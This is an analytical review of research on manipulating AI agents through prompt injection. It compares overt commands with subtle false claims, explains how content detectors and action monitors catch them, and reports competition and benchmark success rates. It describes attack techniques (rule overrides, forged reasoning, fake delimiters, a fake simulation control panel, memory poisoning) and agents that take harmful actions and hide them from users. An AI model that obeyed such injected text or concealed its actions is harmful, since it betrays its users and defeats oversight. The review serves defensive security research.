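# Subtle and Overt Manipulation of AI Agents: Which Succeeds More Often and Which Monitors Detect

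## Overt and subtle manipulation: definitions and measures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for a user, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running code. Such an agent has to read text that strangers wrote, which gives attackers a way to manipulate it. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model serve the attacker instead of the user. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), prompt injection works because models cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

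Suppose a user asks an agent to compare printer suppliers and order from the best one. One seller wants to be chosen. Its printers meet the user's needs but cost more than a rival's, so it would probably lose a fair comparison. The seller controls only the text on its own shop page.

Overt manipulation is text that openly commands an AI agent or claims to override its instructions. For example, a seller can write on its web page that any agent reading it should disregard its user and order from this shop. Subtle manipulation avoids open commands, either by disguising an instruction as ordinary content or by giving none. The seller can disguise the command as routine purchasing procedure by writing in its ordering terms that buyers' systems complete a comparison by registering this shop as preferred supplier. Or it can give no command and falsely state that a rival has recalled its printers.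 An agent that accepts the claim will drop the rival while following the user's request exactly. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that biased, misleading or false information is enough to subvert an agent, and that defences built to find hidden commands are ineffective against it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a situation close to the printer case. A provider could write only the content attached to its own product, and could not see the user's private data, change the public facts about any candidate product or touch the agent's tools. Its text gave the agent general directions to favour the product, relate it to the user's needs and offer follow-up help with it. The tests used GPT-5 as the agent and six models in place of human users. Compared with neutral text, the directions raised the share of episodes in which the user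 chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The product's facts stayed true throughout, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of false claims.

Manipulation can also come from the user. For example, an employee who wants company money to go to a friend's overpriced shop might ask the company's agent to leave out suppliers without next-day delivery, then those without a showroom in town, then those without a certain warranty, until only the friend's shop remains, and then ask it to place the order. These split requests are not prompt injection as defined above, because the manipulator is the user, and *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) leaves direct user instructions out of its classification of injection attacks. The paper does describe a related tactic, in which an outside attacker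 spreads a goal over several documents that look innocuous until the agent combines them. In both cases, each input looks harmless when checked on its own.

The terms for these attacks are only a few years old. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied override commands that a malicious user types into an application built on GPT-3 to make it print a chosen string (goal hijacking) or reveal its own instructions (prompt leaking). Across 35 application prompts, they reached success rates of up to 58.6% and 23.6% respectively. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker other than the user could steer a model through text on a web page or in an email that the model retrieved. They called this "indirect prompt injection". Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, again studied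 attacks by the user, but with persuasion instead of commands. They collected 40 techniques from social science, including foot-in-the-door requests, misrepresentation and false information, and used them to rephrase harmful questions to chat models. Their success rate passed 92% within ten trials on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The percentages from both studies are out of date because the models tested are old.

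### Route, wording and visibility

Greshake and colleagues used "indirect" to describe the route, meaning whether the text reaches the agent from the user or through third-party content. Later writers often use it, or the related word "implicit", for other properties as well, and so merge three scales: route, wording and visibility. The wording is open if the text states a command, and implied if the command is disguised or absent. Visibility depends on whether the user, or a person reading the page, can see the text.

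Two papers from 2026 use "implicit" in different senses. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, it describes wording, because the attack steers an agent's choice among add-on skills without explicitly instructing it to select one. In *Silent Egress*, "implicit prompt injection" describes text that enters through automatic system behaviour the user neither requests nor sees, such as fetching a link's preview data. That text may itself be a blunt command. Other classifications use different criteria. *LoginTrap* (2026) sorts manipulation of web agents into textual, visual and interaction-level attacks. Wording is a criterion only for the interaction-level class, which relies on deceptive design or social engineering rather than on explicit malicious instructions alone.

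The printer case can fill every combination of the three.

| Route | Wording | Visible to the user or reader? | Printer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | Open | Yes | A notice on the shop page orders AI agents to disregard their users and buy here |
| Third party | Open | No | The same order sits in the page's code, in a comment that browsers do not display |
| Third party | Implied | Yes | The ordering terms present the shop's selection as normal procedure |
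| Third party | Implied | No | The page's undisplayed metadata carries the false recall claim |
| User | Open | Yes | The employee tells the agent to drop the company's purchasing rules and buy from the friend |
| User | Open | No | The user pastes in a price list copied from the shop, unaware that it contains a concealed command |
| User | Implied | Yes | The employee narrows the criteria one request at a time |
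| User | Implied | No | The pasted price list contains a concealed false claim about the rival |

"Overt" and "subtle" refer only to the wording. The command in the page's code is overt even though no shopper will see it, and the recall claim is subtle even in large type at the top of the page.

Some cases are hard to place on these scales. The pasted price list comes from the seller but arrives in the user's message, a case that Greshake and colleagues list as user-driven injection. Chang and colleagues label visibility relative to a specified view, so a comment absent from the browser window becomes visible to someone who opens the page's code. They also keep visibility separate from interpretability. An encoded string in the middle of a page is visible even if no ordinary reader could understand it.

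Wording is the hardest of the three to judge, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user asked for. A line asking buyers to send their order number to the sales desk is legitimate if the user told the agent to follow the shop's ordering steps, but the agent should not act on it if the user asked only for a price comparison. Chang and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that an injected instruction has to be classified together with the user's task and the system's policies. Researchers who build test sets need a simpler rule. In *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of detectors for web agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled a malicious text as containing explicit instructions only when two human annotators agreed that it did. Disputed texts were therefore grouped with those without explicit instructions, so that group may include some thinly disguised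 commands.

### Monitors and measures

A monitor is any automatic check for manipulation in what the agent reads, computes or does. A content detector classifies incoming text or images as malicious or benign. In the printer case, it would examine the seller's page. An action monitor evaluates the agent's proposed or completed actions. In the printer case, it would check whether an order from this shop follows from what the user asked for, regardless of what the page contained.

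The text detectors in *WAInjectBench* fall into three main types. Some prompt a language model to judge the text, some train a classifier on embeddings (numerical representations of the text), and some fine-tune a language model as the classifier. One prompting method, known-answer detection, shows why wording could matter so much. The detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't return the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags the text. The false recall claim contains no instructions, so one would expect the model to return the key and the page to pass. Liu and colleagues found that current detectors largely miss text without explicit instructions, although known-answer detection also missed nearly all the text with them.

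The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public attack competition, divides successes by all attempts, including those that participants tried out but never submitted for judging. Counting only submissions would have given higher rates. Wang and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent recommended the provider's product and whether the simulated user then chose it. They did not count tentative interest as a choice.

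Measuring subtle manipulation also requires a baseline, because some agents would have picked the seller's printer anyway. A baseline matters little for an open command to do something bizarre, which agents would rarely do unprompted. If, hypothetically, 30% of agents pick the printer when the page is neutral and 45% do when it carries the false claim, the manipulation accounts for 15 percentage points, and reporting only the 45% would overstate its effect. Wang and colleagues ran each task with both neutral and manipulated text and reported the difference.

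An attack is concealed if the agent's final answer to the user shows no sign of it. Concealment differs from visibility, which concerns the input text. For example, an agent might follow a command in plain view on a shop page, then report only that it has ordered the best printer. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, with a score above 7 needed to pass. Most of their 41 scenarios required an attack to pass both checks. In those scenarios, an attack failed if the agent took the harmful action but admitted it to the user.

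For monitors there are two standard measures. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the size of the item. The combined text detector in *WAInjectBench* wrongly flagged 2.48% of benign comments and issue reports, which sounds tolerable. But the pages in that part of the data held 6.717 such segments on average, and one false alarm is enough to condemn a page. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate per page is

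1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155.

An agent that visits 20 honest pages of that kind while comparing printers would run into about three false alarms.

### Undetected success

Neither a success rate nor a detection rate tells the user how often manipulation gets through. Let s be the attack success rate without a monitor, and let d be the share of successful attacks that the monitor stops. The rate of undetected success is then

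s(1 − d).

In a hypothetical example, overt manipulation succeeds in 40% of attempts without a monitor, and adding a monitor stops 95% of those successes. Subtle manipulation succeeds in 20% of attempts without a monitor, but the monitor stops only 30% of those successes.

- Overt: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02
- Subtle: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

Subtle manipulation succeeds half as often as overt manipulation on the unprotected agent, but seven times as often on the protected one. With these values of d, it would need a success rate of only about 3% on the unprotected agent to match overt manipulation on the protected one. Other values can reverse the order, and finding out which values are realistic requires measurement.

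The formula holds only if d is the detection rate for successful attacks. Most attempts fail (about 3% succeeded in the competition of Dziemian and colleagues), so a detection rate over all attempts mainly describes failures, which may be easier to spot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that the monitor flags 900 of the 970 failures but only 3 of the 30 successes. Its detection rate over all attempts is 90.3%. With that rate, the formula predicts about 3 undetected successes per 1,000 attempts, when there are actually 27. The formula can also overestimate undetected successes if the attacks that work are the most blatant.

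Collecting attacks that worked once does not fully solve the problem, because the same attack on the same model does not always work when Dziemian and colleagues rerun it. The safest course is to record the agent's behaviour and the monitor's verdict for the same run. A flag also counts towards d only if it has some effect. An action monitor that flags the printer order after the payment has gone through has detected the manipulation but not stopped it.

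Few studies report d in this strict sense, so rough estimates are needed. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* reports a matched comparison in which the implicit attack succeeded in 73.5% of cases and explicit steering in 83.3%. Human reviewers blocked the implicit attack in 2.9% of judgments and the explicit one in 91.4%. Multiplying each success rate by the share of judgments that did not block the attack gives undetected success of about 0.71 for the implicit attack and 0.07 for the explicit one. Five inspectors based on language models let through 82.9% of implicit attacks and 37.4% of explicit ones on average, which gives about 0.61 and 0.31. The implicit attack's estimated undetected success is therefore about ten times the explicit one's with human reviewers and about twice with the automated inspectors. These estimates assume that reviewers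 and inspectors block successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones, which the percentages alone cannot establish.

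## What a public attack competition shows about success

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents through the content that the agents read. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and monitoring for AI agents, ran it for three weeks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) puts the prize money at $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues report in their paper on the results that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They also break the attempts down by strategy, which allows a rough comparison of open commands with disguised ones.

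### How the competition worked

In each scenario, the participant saw the agent's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the harmful action to bring about, but not the model's name. The participant then wrote text for one slot in the content the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant's text appeared among the existing reviews and had to make the assistant post one star while telling the user it had posted five. In a coding scenario, the text appeared in a project's documentation, and the goal was to make the agent rewrite a test so that it always passed. In a computer-use scenario, the agent was buying a single pack of coffee, and the participant had to make it choose a three-pack.

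In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it. The language model that judged the agent's final answer did not receive the attacker's text. In some scenarios, this model also checked for a false justification, for example that a destructive command was routine maintenance.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After setting aside four pilot scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

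These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack counted only if the agent's final answer did not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed this check in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of such cases passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The answers that failed would not necessarily have warned its users, because even a faint hint of something odd was enough to fail the check.

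### Success by strategy

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash describe the strategies in every submission, up to eight for each, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped similar descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, used language models to summarise and condense these, and settled on the list of 27 strategies after inspecting the results by hand. They then tagged every attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average. A strategy's success rate is the share of attempts with its tag that succeeded.

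The table lists 15 of the 27. The classification by wording follows the earlier definitions of overt and subtle and is not part of the original analysis. "Forged source" marks text that imitates another part of the agent's input, such as its own reasoning or a user message, whether or not it contains an open command.

| Strategy | Wording | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the agent's own reasoning | Forged source | 13,878 | 4.3% |
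| Tell the agent to stop thinking critically | Overt | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Promise rewards or threaten punishment | Overt | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Imitate the markers that separate parts of the input | Forged source | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Forge messages from the user or the agent | Forged source | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Argue that the action is justified | Subtle | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Claim that other people approve | Subtle | 15,137 | 3.5% |
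| Openly override the rules | Overt | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Embed the attack in legitimate content | Subtle | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Impersonate an authority or the user | Either | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claim urgency | Either | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Present the action as a step towards the user's goal | Subtle | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Order the agent to act silently | Overt | 119,485 | 3.0% |
| Give words a false meaning | Subtle | 34,273 | 1.9% |
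| Appeal to emotions | Subtle | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The natural reading is that wording hardly matters. Openly overriding the rules succeeded as often as embedding the attack in legitimate content or impersonating an authority, and 24 of the 27 strategies lie between 3.0% and 4.3%. Two of the three exceptions are subtle strategies, and both did worse than the open commands. (The third is switching to another language, at 1.9%.)

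The result for emotional appeals rests on about 18 successes, so a few participants could have changed it. The low rate for false meanings rests on about 650, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the published example of this strategy, the attacker claims that a setting which removes safety checks makes the program stricter. Of all the strategies, this is the closest to the false recall claim in the printer case, because it relies on misinformation. But a model may already know what the setting does, whereas an agent comparing printers does not already know whether a rival's printer has been recalled. The low rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well false claims work when they are harder to check.

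Participants often used open commands to try to conceal their attacks. In 44% of attempts, they ordered the agent to act silently. In 28,764 attempts, they dictated what the agent should tell the user, and 3.9% of these succeeded.

### What the similar rates leave open

Many attempts count towards both overt and subtle strategies because attempts carry several tags. For example, Dziemian and colleagues illustrate embedding in legitimate content with an ordinary email and an attached voice memo transcript that plainly orders the agent to open the garage door and keep quiet about it. This overlap can hide a real difference in success rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attempts both override the rules and use a legitimate context, and 35 of them succeed. Of 200 others that only override the rules, 4 succeed (2%), and of 200 that only use a legitimate context, 8 succeed (4%).

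- Override: (35 + 4) / 1,200 = 3.3%
- Legitimate context: (35 + 8) / 1,200 = 3.6%

The disguised attacks do twice as well as the open ones when each stands alone, but the rates by tag are almost equal.

Combining strategies may have helped. Successful attempts had about 4.3 strategy tags on average, compared with 4.0 for all attempts, as estimated from each strategy's number of attempts and success rate. The difference may also exist because better attackers wrote longer and more elaborate texts.

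Participants chose their own strategies instead of getting them at random, and the 50 most active people produced about 88% of the activity. A strategy's success rate therefore partly reflects the skill of the people who favored it. Dziemian and colleagues note that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy. They left these repeats in the data because they saw no clear way to remove them.

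Such repetition can make a large collection of attacks less informative than it looks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks of two automated tools. The model trained on one tool's 7,132 successes was easier to attack than the model trained on the other's 4,282. New attacks hijacked the first in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the second. The researchers attributed this partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks. The test was small and involved no human attackers, but it gives a reason not to treat the 50,086 override attempts as independent trials.

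A strategy also looks more successful if people happened to use it more against weak models. An attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as likely to succeed as one against Opus 4.5. A fair comparison would keep the goal, scenario and model the same and change only the wording, but the competition had a different purpose. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such contests as valuable for revealing the kinds of attacks that dedicated adversaries can find.

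The conditions also removed one of the main reasons to be subtle. The organisers asked model vendors to switch off any filters that would normally screen for attacks, so participants didn't have to worry about a filter catching obvious commands. The concealment requirement gave them no reason to disguise those commands either, because it applied only to the agent's answer. The competition results can therefore be used to estimate s in the formula for undetected success, s(1 − d), but not d.

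Some of the harmful actions were much closer to the agent's task than others. The shopping assistant was going to post a review anyway, and the attacker only had to change the number of stars. Even a blunt command can pass for part of the job when it asks for such a small change. Opening a garage door has little to do with reading an email, so a blunt command to open one might stand out more. The rates by strategy pool all the scenarios, so they cannot show whether open commands do worse when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. Experiments that vary task relevance can test this directly.

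Attacks that included open commands worked about as often as attacks that included a disguise, averaged over a mixed set of scenarios with no filter in place. The competition cannot show whether rewriting a given attack in subtler words would have made it more likely to succeed.

### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% worked on other, more vulnerable models.

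Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. The transfer rates do not show that the simple attacks were the overt ones, or that subtlety is what beats a robust model. One would expect an attack that beats a robust model to transfer better whatever its wording, because it has already passed a stricter test than one that beats a vulnerable model. The sample of 44 is also small.

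The available evidence on strategies suggests, if anything, that overt attacks work better than subtle ones. Imitating the agent's reasoning was among the three most successful strategies against both the Claude and the GPT models, and both families were also more susceptible to fake markers between parts of the input. In the reruns, the leading strategies were fake markers, forged messages and writing out the exact tool call that the attacker wanted, which each succeeded around 30% of the time. None of these relies on sounding like ordinary content. However, the reruns contain far more attacks from weak models than from strong ones, so this ranking mostly describes what worked on the weak ones.

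Some attacks needed only small changes to work across scenarios. In the most widely applicable template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel with authority over it. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another template, a formal document declaring the usual guidelines void, worked in eight scenarios. A third, which began with harmless content such as a job application before giving its commands, worked in only three scenarios but on nine models.

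The method favours overt attacks, which may explain their apparent advantage here. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks with very similar text. An attacker can paste the same control panel into a shop page and a code repository, whereas a disguised attack has to be reworded to fit each setting. A false purchasing procedure and a false coding guideline could use the same trick but share almost no words.

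A different competition suggests that such tricks do recur. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports on 1,433 winning attacks from the AgentBeats Security Arena, which Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley. A fake executive approval that deceived an expense agent was essentially the same trick as an attack that made a supply agent inflate an order fiftyfold. The two attacks used different vocabulary, so a search for matching text could easily miss the connection.

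### The 2025 competition

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on an earlier Gray Swan competition, which ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 succeeded. Participants could attack as the user, in the chat, or through third-party content. The average success rate was 5.7% for attacks in the chat and 27.1% for indirect attacks. (Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only 3.4%, so these averages must use a different denominator.)

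The higher figure is not evidence that subtle manipulation succeeds more often, because "indirect" again describes how the attack reached the agent, not how subtle the attack was. The comparison between routes is also uncertain because the scenarios differed. In the published examples, participants used the chat to obtain another patient's medical records, and used an event listing to make an agent delete the user's calendar.

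Zou and colleagues describe common strategies but do not rank them by success. One of the most common was to override the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent. Some participants replaced these instructions entirely, and others only added an exception to one rule. Variants of this strategy worked against every model and in every scenario. Two other common strategies were to imitate the model's reasoning and to pretend a new session had begun. How often a strategy appears among the successful attacks depends heavily on how often people tried it, so we cannot infer its success rate from how common it is.

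The scoring rules could also exclude subtle manipulation. In one scenario, participants had to get a sales agent to charge far more for insulin than the law allowed and to acknowledge that it was breaking legal and moral standards for profit. One participant persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which seemed to justify ten times the price. The agent reported that it had completed the sale, and the automated judge accepted the attack. Zou and colleagues treat this as a judging error because the participant had made the agent believe that the sale was legitimate. But making a harmful act look proper with a false claim is a central case of subtle manipulation, so a rule that requires knowing wrongdoing will undercount it.

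### Later rounds and newer models

The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena promised quarterly updates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives results on a benchmark from the first quarter of 2026. The benchmark's attacks appear to come from a later round, because the competition that produced them included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not among the original 13 models. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that it replaced the one from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score.

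On the new benchmark, the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not comparable with the original 0.5% for Opus 4.5, because they come from a selected set of attacks on models that reasoned before answering, whereas reasoning was off by default in the original competition. They may also overstate the security of participating companies' models, since Gray Swan gives developers the attack data on their own models to help them train defences. Comparisons between models also do not show how an attack's wording affects its success.

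Several of the original models now have successors: Opus 5 for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success rates can differ widely between a model and its successor. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, the selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened its platform in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes.

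OpenAI has tested an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of the Arena. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of them. This suggests that a stronger attacker can do better under similar conditions, although Dziemian and colleagues had described their success rates as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and the target action.

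An early version of GPT-Red also found a form of fake reasoning that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same method now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the competition, attempts with fake reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time across all models. The tests differ, so the exact gap means little, but the success rate of a single strategy can evidently range from a few per cent to over 95% depending on the attacker and the model. That range is much larger than the difference between 3.4% and 4.3% in the competition's ranking.

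## Experiments on wording, relevance and gradual requests

In the competition, wording varied along with the attacker's skill, the scenario and the model, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Controlled experiments can hold some of these factors fixed. In the experiments covered here, the attacker still wants the agent to follow an instruction, but researchers vary how the instruction looks, what it asks for or how many steps it takes.

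Such experiments need to separate wording from task relevance, which is how close the attacker's goal is to what the user asked for. In the printer case, the seller can combine them in any way:

| | Goal close to the user's request | Goal far from the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | The page orders AI agents to buy this shop's printer | The page orders AI agents to send the seller the user's contact list |
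| Disguised instruction | The ordering terms present buying from this shop as the normal last step of a comparison | The ordering terms present sharing the contact list as routine account setup |

Suppose the disguised order to buy a printer works more often than the open order to send the contact list. The disguise may have helped, but so may the fact that the user already wanted to buy a printer. Comparing these two attacks cannot show which factor mattered.

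### Relevance to the task

StakeBench, a set of attacks on web agents in a simulated online shop, includes a direct test of relevance. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the 264 attacks three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs. Each agent paired one of two programs that operate a web browser, BrowserUse or NanoBrowser, with one of two models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action in the shop rather than just recommending it.

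StakeBench's overall figures compare attack routes rather than the wording of attacks. Attacks in the user's own input succeeded in 77–92% of runs, depending on the agent, and attacks in shop content such as reviews succeeded in 42–69%. An attacker who can write in the user's input has much stronger access, and the two routes also used different attack templates.

To test relevance, Wang and colleagues took an attack meant to make the agent buy a particular product and varied how far its goal was from the user's.

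| Attacker's goal | Success on BrowserUse | Success on NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a product from the category the user wants | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Buy a product from another category | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6% | 27.8% |

Moving the product to another category cut the success rate by more than half on both programs. The percentages are consistent with 72 runs per condition, so drops of 40 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

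The results for goals other than buying are harder to interpret. BrowserUse behaved erratically in 26% of these runs, for example by looping, compared with 11% for the closest goal. NanoBrowser failed the user's task in 49% of them, compared with 8% for the closest goal. Some of these attacks may have failed because the agent got confused rather than because it recognised the instruction as foreign.

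Relevance may help an attack succeed by bringing the injected request within what the user has permitted. In one of StakeBench's purchase attacks, the user had told the agent to buy a different item if the reviews recommended one. An agent buying a printer under those instructions has a reason to act on a fake review that recommends another printer, but little reason to act on one that recommends a blender.

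Another StakeBench test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the user's request but kept the malicious text the same, so the attacker's wording cannot explain the differences in results. The attack succeeded in 77.8% of runs with the full request, in 66.0% when the request left out permission to complete purchases with the saved account details, and in 61.1% when it left out that the user was in a hurry.

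Goals less related to the task are often also more harmful, which makes relevance look more important than it is. In the main runs with GPT-5, the agents bought the attacker's product in 83–100% of cases but leaked the user's order or personal data in only 0–3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ranges were 53–75% and 11–53%. Posting a user's address in a public review has little to do with shopping, but GPT-5 may have refused because it is also harmful. The test with product categories is more informative about relevance because both goals are ordinary purchases.

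Relevance also matters when the attack comes before the user's request. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that keep notes about the user between conversations. Text that an attacker plants in a document makes the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as a standing preference for one brand. The memory causes harm only if the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

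Pulipaka and colleagues tested 200 poisoned memories meant to change an agent's actions and 200 meant to change what an assistant says in conversation. The user's later request was on a related topic in half of each set and an unrelated one in the other half. The table gives the share of sessions in which the poisoned memory affected the model's behaviour once it was in context.

| Model | Actions, related request | Actions, unrelated request | Conversation, related request | Conversation, unrelated request |
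|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 14% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 6% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 17% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12% | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80% | 11% | 85% | 6% |

Retrieval widened the gap. In the main tests, a separate model chose which memories to load for each request. It loaded the poisoned memory in 94–98% of the related action tasks and in 13–18% of the unrelated ones. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the rates for retrieval and use gives about 81% for related tasks (0.98 × 0.83) and 2% for unrelated ones (0.13 × 0.14). Some assistants, including ChatGPT according to Pulipaka and colleagues, load every stored memory into every conversation, so the poisoned memory would reach the model whatever the user asked.

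These figures leave out the storage stage, where the models differed widely. Under the stronger of two attacks, GPT-5.4 stored 97% of the action memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. With all three stages included, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related action tasks, depending on the model, and in 0–5% of unrelated ones.

The wording of the attack does not explain the gap between related and unrelated requests. For the action tasks, Pulipaka and colleagues created the unrelated condition by shuffling the users' requests and files among the test cases without moving the poisoned memories. However, unrelated requests also give a memory fewer chances to have an effect. A memory recording that the user always orders from one printer shop cannot affect a request to proofread a letter, however easily the agent is manipulated. The results therefore show when a planted instruction takes effect,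 but they are weaker evidence of how readily a model follows it. StakeBench tests this better, because the agent could have bought the attacker's product in either category.

### Framing

Framing is the kind of text in which an attacker places an instruction, such as a support ticket or a help article. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies where inside a model the decision to comply arises, but it also reports how often attacks worked under different framings. The researchers told Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to act as a customer service assistant and answer only questions about its company. An attack succeeded if the model dropped this role and followed the injected instruction.

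In a pilot with 60 inputs, attacks framed as support tickets succeeded 44 times (73%). In a larger set of 600 inputs, the instruction was placed in simulated search results from a knowledge base, and 150 attacks succeeded (25%). Direct attacks, in which the user's message simply stated the instruction, succeeded 28% of the time, far less often than the support tickets and slightly more often than the search results.

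The gap is too large for sampling error (the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 61% to 83%), but it does not show that support tickets disguise instructions especially well, because it could come from the topics or the instructions themselves. The larger set covered 300 topics with two introductory phrasings each, so it differed from the pilot in more than its framing, and Wen and colleagues do not report presenting the same instructions in both forms. They make no general claim about whether placing an instruction in retrieved content makes it more or less effective, because their own results conflict.

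The support-ticket framing may also have made the request seem more relevant to the assistant's job, since a customer service assistant handles tickets but only consults a knowledge base. The experiment used one small chat model without tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to how larger agents behave.

The storage stage of the memory attack allows a better comparison of wordings. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant the same false memories in the same set of documents, using either a fabricated user review that contained the memory or an instruction pattern that an automated search had refined over many attempts. The table shows how often models that managed their own memory stored the memories aimed at conversation.

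| Model | Fabricated review | Refined instruction pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

The text around an instruction can thus turn almost certain failure into almost certain success, even when the goal and the document stay the same. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of subtlety, because the fabricated review, which looks like ordinary content and did worse, was not chosen through a comparable search. An equally long search for better fake reviews might have closed much of the gap.

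StakeBench also has two versions of some goals. For the goal of making an agent order the same product several times, one version placed instructions in a review and the other used false claims about how the shop fulfils orders.

| Agent | Instructions in a review | False claims about fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 0% | 66.7% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 36.1% |
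| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% | 13.9% |

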